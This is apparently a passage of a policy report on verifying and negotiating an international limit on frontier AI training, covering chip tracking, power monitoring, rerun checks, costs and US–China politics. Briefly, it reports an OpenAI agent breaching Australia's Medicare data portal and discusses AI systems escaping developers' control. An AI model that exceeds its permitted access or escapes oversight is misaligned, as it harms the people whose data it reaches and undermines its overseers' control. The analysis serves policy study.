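The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips outside China, so inspectors could count the chips at its factories and record a serial number for each. They would need the same access to China's factories. Owners would also have to declare the millions of chips already in use. Even if inspectors accounted for 95% of five million chips, the other 250,000 would be enough for a very large secret training run.

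Owners would then report every sale, and inspectors would compare the reports with the factory records. American export controls show how hard it is to track chips without the buyers' cooperation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

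Chips could help report their own location. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. If a smuggler disconnected the chip, it would stop replying, which would give inspectors a reason to look for it.

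Electricity use provides a separate check. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment and a substation that satellites can photograph. Inspectors can also compare the site's electricity use with the number of chips its owner has declared. This shows only roughly how much computing the site could have done. It doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, because running a model for customers can use about as much power.

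Inspectors inside the data centre could count the chips and check their serial numbers. They would also compare the work the owner declared with the total the chips could have done. If 100,000 chips ran at full power but the declared jobs needed only 60,000, the owner would have to explain the difference.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The owner would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them and see whether they got the next saved copy. If the owner had divided a run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval and would use only 0.6% of the original computing.

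### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of this speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A foreign government would have a good chance of finding it from satellite photographs alone.

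Suppose the company splits the training run across ten sites. Each has 10,000 chips and draws 14 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres, so satellite photographs would reveal much less. But the company still needs 100,000 chips, and the factory and sales records would show them.

Inspectors might also notice the traffic between the sites. If the model has a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes, a complete copy is 2 terabytes. Sites that exchanged full updates every ten seconds would each send 1.6 terabits a second, which is a lot even for a data centre. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method, DiLoCo, that reduced communication about 500-fold in experiments with small models. If it worked as well for this model, each site would send 3.2 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial connection could carry.

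Better algorithms are a bigger problem for inspectors than splitting the training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. The current rate is probably higher, since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The table therefore shows what a company would need to match the original model, using the same kind of chip for 100 days, at both the threefold rate and an assumed rate of tenfold a year.

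| | Chips | Operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, at one site | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 140 MW |
| Now, at each of ten sites | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 14 MW |
| After three years at threefold a year, in total | 3,700 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 MW |
| The same, at each of ten sites | 370 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 MW |
| After three years at tenfold a year, in total | 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.14 MW |
| The same, at each of ten sites | 10 | 3.5 × 10²² | 0.014 MW |

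At the threefold rate, the run would still break MIRI's limit after three years. Sales records could reveal a purchase of 3,700 chips, but satellites could not pick out ten sites that each used half a megawatt. At the tenfold rate, the whole run would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold for a ban and each site would have fewer than the 16 chips that require monitoring, so inspectors would probably need an informant to find the run.

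A limit on compute can delay a dangerous model but cannot prevent it permanently unless governments keep lowering the limit or also slow the research. Each reduction is harder than the last because it brings more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Limits on research are even harder to check, since developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

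### Six ways to check

The main technical study of these checks is Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. It covers computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of these chips were genuine and followed the rules, and that nobody was secretly using chips in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

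| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they do | States may not trust the manufacturer; owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work and rerun parts of it | Inspectors need their own secure computers, and a cheat might design data to fool them |
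| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Trained staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | A government may be unable to show its evidence to others |

The last three need little new technology, and governments could start using them fairly soon. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the first three until researchers solve several problems. For example, there is no established way yet to prove from intercepted data that a group of chips did only the declared work. AI models can also give slightly different results when the same calculation runs twice, which makes it harder to tell an honest rerun from a false one. The researchers recommend pilot projects and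 contests in which experts try to defeat the devices.

Cost is unlikely to be the deciding obstacle, although some of these methods would be expensive, especially replacing chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips in the example would cost $3 billion, so a $30 million monitoring system would add only 1%. The time needed is a bigger problem, because if governments waited for the devices to be reliable before negotiating, better algorithms might by then have made large training runs unnecessary for the models they wanted to limit.

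The six methods also depend on each other. A network tap can only monitor chips that inspectors already know about, so finding a hidden data centre depends on sales records, spies and informants. These sources can miss a secret programme for a long time. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments had no senior insider's account of it until a scientist defected in 1989.

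A rule could be useless even if compliance with it could be checked perfectly. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model stayed below a certain number of operations does not show that it is safe.

### What inspectors would learn

The transparency–security trade-off applies to these checks too. The most valuable secret inspectors could learn is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The 2 terabytes of weights in the example would fit on a portable drive, so an inspector could carry them away, which a nuclear inspector cannot do with an enrichment plant. Anyone who copied the weights would have the finished product of a 100-day training run.

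The most obvious way to check a training run is to have inspectors rerun part of it, but this also reveals the most, because they need the weights, the code and the data. Several techniques could reduce the exposure.

| Secret | How inspection could expose it | Proposed protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspectors copy them during a rerun | Reruns on a sealed computer that both sides guard | Everything on that computer, if either side breaks in |
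| Training methods and data | Inspectors read the code | Automatic checks that report only whether the rules were kept | Whatever inspectors must learn to investigate a failed check |
| Military and intelligence work | Activity at a shared data centre rises before an operation | Monitoring of large training runs only | The size and timing of the remaining work |
| Location and weaknesses of data centres | Visitors see power lines, cooling and guards | Fewer visits and more remote sensors | Most of what satellites already show |

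A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, can help with the first two. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. A company could therefore give inspectors a fingerprint of each copy saved during training and keep the copies. If the inspectors later chose one interval to check, the company would load the copies from its start and end into the sealed computer, which would confirm that they matched the fingerprints and repeat the training between them. Like the X-ray scanner that American engineers built for the INF Treaty, the computer would let inspectors verify one narrow fact while revealing little else.

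The hard part is agreeing on who builds the monitoring equipment, because a device that reads all the traffic between a rival's AI chips would be very useful to a spy. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden functions for tracking or disabling them. Nvidia denied that they did. Security features that reported to foreign inspectors would be what the regulators said they feared. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and scanning finished chips to check that they match, but list this matching among the unsolved problems.

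Military data centres would be the hardest sites to check. If a treaty exempted them, a government could move its banned training there, but inspecting them would mean letting inspectors into buildings that also handled intelligence and war planning. Negotiators might allow each side a few exempt sites with a fixed number of chips, too few for a frontier training run. Inspectors would then check only how many chips and how much power went in. This would work as long as frontier training needed far more chips than the armed forces wanted to keep private.

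The trade-off still looks less severe for large training runs than for cyber weapons, because an inspector who measures a data centre's electricity use learns very little about the model inside. Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be too hard to distinguish from civil AI and too risky to inspect. They are probably right about how armies use finished models, which run on ordinary computers alongside other software. Training the largest models is easier to distinguish from other activities, at least for now.

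Better verification could also give China more access to chips, which it wants. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American companies could then sell more, and Chinese buyers would have a reason to accept monitoring. A treaty that left the export controls in place would not give them that reason.

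### Copies, open weights and scattered training

Compute limits work best before a model is trained. Afterward, a thief can copy its weights in hours, and inspectors watching chip factories would not notice. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation needs much less compute than the original training, so a company that stayed within a compute limit could still end up with a model nearly as capable as one trained above it.

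Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No government can recall these files, and users can train the models further or remove their safeguards with a small number of chips. A treaty would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its release, which means testing it as well as counting the operations used to train it. Ivanov's result suggests that later training could make even a model that was acceptable when released considerably more capable.

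But someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. If one copy needs a server with eight chips, the 100,000 chips in the example could run 12,500 copies at once, while someone with 80 chips could run ten. Monitoring large groups of chips would still limit uses that need many copies, such as a company replacing its research staff with AI or an attacker breaking into thousands of networks at the same time. It would do little to limit uses that need only one copy, such as advising someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

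Training is also becoming easier to spread across many sites. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers in several countries, and the next year it used a similar network for reinforcement learning on a larger model. Both models were tiny by frontier standards, so they do not show that volunteers or smugglers could match the leading companies. But reinforcement learning suits scattered sites unusually well, because much of the work is done by copies of the model that attempt tasks separately and send back their answers, which are far smaller than the weights. To an outside observer, this work also looks much like serving customers. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which inspectors would find harder to recognise than any other kind of training.

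## Do the other obstacles weigh more heavily on frontier AI?

Even with perfect inspections, governments would not agree to a treaty if they thought the disadvantages of a limit outweighed its benefits. Some of the other obstacles are much greater for frontier AI than for earlier technologies, and a few are smaller.

### What a limit would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI data centres, by Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year earlier. The total is rough, because the companies report these figures differently and some of the money is not for data centres. But Morgan Stanley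 reached a similar figure for a different group of seven companies, according to *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026).

None of the seven failed cases had as much civil investment at stake so early as frontier AI does. The chemical industry was very large when it accepted inspectors, but the ban on chemical weapons cost it no sales, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the product that AI companies sell.

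The closest earlier case is the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted what companies sold. But it let manufacturers cut back gradually and sell substitutes. An AI company that could not train a better model would have only its existing ones to sell. Data centres could still run those models, so a limit on training would not waste the whole $3 trillion. But the companies signed these contracts expecting demand to grow. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which leaves them less able to accept slower growth.

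The same figures support one argument for a limit. Gartner, a research company, has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. If each company is spending mainly because its rivals are, a shared limit would save them all money, as an arms treaty would for rival states. So far, the companies have shown more interest in raising money than in limiting what they spend. Civil value is a greater obstacle to agreement for AI than in any earlier case.

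### Private owners

Private companies own the leading AI models, and they can lobby against a treaty or move work abroad. The American government, by contrast, owned its atomic bombs and could have given them up without asking a company.

Private ownership matters less than it appears to, because governments already have a good deal of power over these companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei does not name the models or explain what legal power the government used, but if the account is right, the US government can already stop a release. The Chinese government has at least as much control over its own companies.

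Private ownership makes AI harder to limit than atomic energy was in 1946, but not clearly harder than chemicals were. Chemical companies were also private, and they asked for wider inspections than their government wanted.

### The hope of a decisive lead

Whether a country had a lead, or hoped to gain one, best distinguished the earlier failures from the successes. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A government that believes this has strong reasons to seek a lead in AI and to fear another country gaining one.

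In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a state would gain from new weapons, the better its rival must be at detecting cheating. In the earlier worked example, new weapons would let state B expect 7 out of disputed stakes worth 10, and its rival needed about a 24% chance of detecting each unsuccessful attempt to cheat. If the weapons would win B all 10, the required chance rises to about 61%.

The actual lead is much shorter than the four-year American lead in atomic weapons. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap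 of four months in early 2026.

These figures compare only publicly available models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers also know which tests matter to buyers and can train for them. Still, in a separate test in October, the company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

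A close race could help negotiators. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that rough military equality was one of the few things that might have saved international control of atomic energy, and neither the United States nor China would now have to give up a long monopoly. But a three-month lead is worth more when models improve quickly, and some people expect a small lead to become permanent once AI helps to build its successors. Nobody knows whether this will happen, which makes agreement harder because each government can believe that it would win. This obstacle looks about as hard to overcome for AI as it did for the atomic bomb in 1946.

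The short gap between the leading models and open-weight ones would also weaken an agreement between the leading companies. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first bomb. But if open-weight models stay three or four months behind, anyone with enough chips could download a model at the agreed limit within about that time. The agreement would therefore have to cover from the start any companies that publish their weights.

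### Thirteen years and eight months

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, released *ARC-AGI-3*. People could solve all of its puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 79% on the standard version, according to figures Mowshowitz collected.

The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013 and have so far produced a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said the result would "drag out discussions for years". Even the quickest of the earlier successes took longer than those eight months.

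| Subject | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | Treaty text, September 1997 | 11 months |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Report of ozone loss over Antarctica, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Inspections for biological weapons | First talks, 1995 | Collapse, 2001 | More than 6 years |
| Autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks, November 2013 | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | 13 years |
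| Chemical weapons | First work in Geneva, early 1970s | Treaty text, September 1992 | About 20 years |

The comparison is a little unfair to diplomats. One test score is a narrow measure of progress, and a model can improve at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. The autonomous weapons talks were slow mainly because Russia and the United States did not want a treaty, and the talks would probably have been just as slow if the technology had not been advancing. When the main governments want an agreement, they can finish one in two or three years.

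Two or three years is still a long time for AI, but a treaty does not have to fix its limits for good. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification, and if they cannot reach consensus, a large majority can bind the rest. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main chemicals. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a limit on compute as algorithms improved. But governments would have to let others outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security, which the Montreal Protocol did not require of its members.

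Speed also makes cheating more tempting, because a secret programme can succeed sooner. Suppose the programme's chance of success in each period of the worked example rises from 20% to 40%, and success would still win everything. State B would then gain by cheating even if its rival were certain to detect every failed attempt. Of all the obstacles, speed most clearly makes AI harder to limit than anything governments have tried to limit before.

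### The cryptography findings of 2026

A dispute in December 2026 shows how hard it is for one country to keep this kind of knowledge to itself. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies have not broken the encryption, but VandeHei reports that they and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they plausibly could with enough computing power.

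The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. The companies restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, but they defended the research. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

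The companies have the better argument about how long the secret can last. Two teams found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same without stealing anything. The announcement also helps other researchers, who now know there is something to find, just as Soviet physicists learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Ollie Whitehouse, a British official, also told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

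Officials still had good reason to want a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption, which lacks the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. If Chinese models reach the same ability three to six months after American ones, a pause by American companies would protect users only briefly, but even a few months would let more of them switch. A longer pause would need China's agreement, and neither country could easily check what mathematics the other's models were working on.

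### Scarce chips

Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. This gives governments an unusually good place to apply a limit. No such bottleneck exists for cyber weapons or for experiments on pathogens.

But atomic energy seemed to have one. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy up the world's uranium, and General Groves expected a shortage of good ore to delay a Soviet bomb for many years. But the Soviet Union mined uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and tested a bomb in 1949. The attempt to control the supply did not preserve the atomic monopoly or make Stalin more willing to negotiate.

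A chip factory is far harder to replace than a mine. But American limits on chip sales have not kept Chinese models far behind, partly because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. The United States moved to restrict this remote access in November 2026 (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

The location of the factories would also complicate inspections. Most of the leading ones are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so the two sides would have to agree on who could admit inspectors. As long as the United States uses the bottleneck to hold China back, China has a strong reason to build its own factories, which would make a later treaty harder to enforce. Scarce chips make AI easier to limit than most of the earlier technologies, but this advantage will shrink.

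### A danger to the country that builds it

A highly capable AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as well as others, whereas an atomic bomb was dangerous mainly to other countries. This risk should make a country more willing to accept a limit on its own AI systems.

In the worked example, this can make a large difference. With fast progress and a prize of 10, no amount of detection was enough to deter cheating. Suppose B's leaders believed their own system had a one-in-four chance of ruining them and leaving them with nothing. Success would then be worth only 7.5 to them on average, and a deal would be barely possible, requiring a 98% chance of detecting each failed attempt. If they put the chance of ruin at one half, a 15% chance of detection would be enough.

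An agreement on frontier AI therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger. The experience with pathogens is discouraging, because a shared danger has not led to international limits on experiments or to inspections. Scientists could not agree on how likely an accident was, and AI researchers disagree about as widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

The United States and China both expect better AI to give them power over their rivals, whereas no country expected that from a more transmissible flu virus. A shared danger makes AI easier to limit than the atomic bomb, but that danger has to outweigh a much stronger incentive than it did for the pathogen experiments.

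### Companies that ask for limits

Xinhua noted in September that several leaders of American AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown. Successful companies rarely ask for limits on their main product, though DuPont did in 1986.

Developers' support has helped only when governments also wanted an agreement. Chemical companies improved a treaty that both superpowers had reasons to accept. The atomic scientists' support was not enough to save the American plan of 1946. Trump rejected international regulation of AI within weeks of the companies' first proposals.

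Rivals may also suspect the motives of a leading company that asks everyone to slow down. The suspicion is only partly fair. Amodei's version of a slowdown would keep restrictions on China's access to chips, but the leading companies would also give up growth that they have borrowed heavily to pay for. Industry support removes one possible source of opposition at home but does little to persuade Beijing.

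### Has there been a warning?

On the day of Trump's speech, Guterres told the General Assembly that AI agents were "going rogue". In one case that June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

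A warning can be effective without victims, as when the loss of ozone over Antarctica, which had no known victims, helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. But every government could see the same growing problem in the ozone measurements, and its cause was known. An AI incident usually involves one company, which can say it has fixed the fault, and governments tend to respond with national rules, as Australia did.

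The cryptography findings worried officials sooner because they threatened governments' own secrets. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to adopt the newer encryption immediately. This defence was sensible and required no agreement with a rival.

AI has had more public warnings than cyber weapons or weapons in space had when governments first discussed limiting them. None has been nearly as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Weisiger credits with making American and Soviet leaders afraid of failing to agree. A much worse AI incident might have the same effect, but the bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to a treaty in 1946, and a government could react to a disaster by competing harder.

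### Vetoes and broken promises

The consensus rule should matter less for AI than it did for autonomous weapons. The United States and China could make the most important agreement by themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the INF Treaty, and no third country could veto it. Other countries with advanced chips or strong AI companies would have to join later, but by then they would face pressure from both powers.

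Mistrust between the United States and China is about as bad as it was over cyber weapons. They dispute whether China kept its 2015 pledge on trade secrets, and China sees American chip controls as an attempt to stop its development. Neither country has broken a treaty on frontier AI, since there has never been one. Mistrust alone is unlikely to prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty despite mistrusting each other.

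### What Washington and Beijing say

In his September speech, Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

News reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline has "robust regulations". Opposition to "globalist" rules could still allow a deal with China alone, but most of what such a deal would need would be ruled out if he opposed "robust" ones. Trump had agreed to a dialogue with Xi two months earlier, so it is at least possible that the objection was only to "globalist" rules.

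The Chinese government speaks much more warmly of international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But neither the initiative nor Li's proposal included a limit on the capability of Chinese models. Both gave at least as much attention to access to technology, which China wants and the United States restricts.

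China gives up little by holding its position while the United States refuses to negotiate, much as the Soviet Union gave up little by proposing to destroy all atomic bombs when only the United States had any. Nobody will know how much China would accept until an American government makes a serious offer.

### Feasible or hopeless?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute that wrote the strictest draft treaty, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments can stop superintelligence if they understand the danger. They point out that the superpowers avoided nuclear war without trusting each other, because leaders on both sides expected to lose everything in it. The same fear could make countries keep to a treaty, and those that joined would have to be ready to destroy data centres operated in violation of it.

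The argument works if leaders become convinced that building superintelligence would be suicidal, and Trump's speeches suggest that he is not convinced. Building better AI is also more tempting than starting a nuclear war. A nuclear attack brings immediate disaster, whereas each better model makes money and strengthens the armed forces until something goes badly wrong. A government could believe in the danger and still think it was safe to build the next model.

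Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that Cold War treaties were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hundred hidden ones would not have changed who won a war. But when superintelligence is close, a country that broke an agreement could gain a decisive advantage within months. Any government that took AI seriously enough to want a treaty would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

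This is the strongest argument against a treaty, and the worked example supports it when progress is fast and the winner takes everything. But Aschenbrenner assumes that the country that breaks out can control what it builds. If it probably cannot, it has less reason to break out. The argument also applies less to a treaty that takes effect early, when a country that cheated would still need many months and many chips to get ahead.

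Others expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to dominance in AI would face sabotage from its rivals, first by cyberattack and if necessary by strikes on its data centres, and that each state would hold back to avoid this. However, the rivals would need to know how close the state had come, as treaty inspectors would, and a mistake could start a war.

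### Would a treaty do harm?

Some critics fear that a treaty on frontier AI would preserve the current leaders' advantage. India made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

An equal limit on new models would help China catch up. If American companies had to stop at a certain level and Chinese companies were three months behind, the Chinese companies would reach it three months later. The United States therefore has more reason than China to object to an equal limit, which may be part of why its government does. Countries with few chips and no leading companies have a much stronger complaint than China, because a low ceiling on compute could keep them dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. China could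 also fairly complain about a treaty that left the American chip controls in place.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry more about the concentration of power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. The cryptography case fits their argument, because replacing the weak encryption protects people no matter who finds the flaws next.

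Better defences are not available for every danger, though. Governments can replace an encryption standard in a few years, but they cannot protect everyone against a new virus as quickly. A treaty could also let any company build AI up to a common ceiling, rather than restricting it to a few organisations. The danger of concentrated power would then come mainly from whoever ran the monitoring, and from any military projects that the great powers insisted on exempting.
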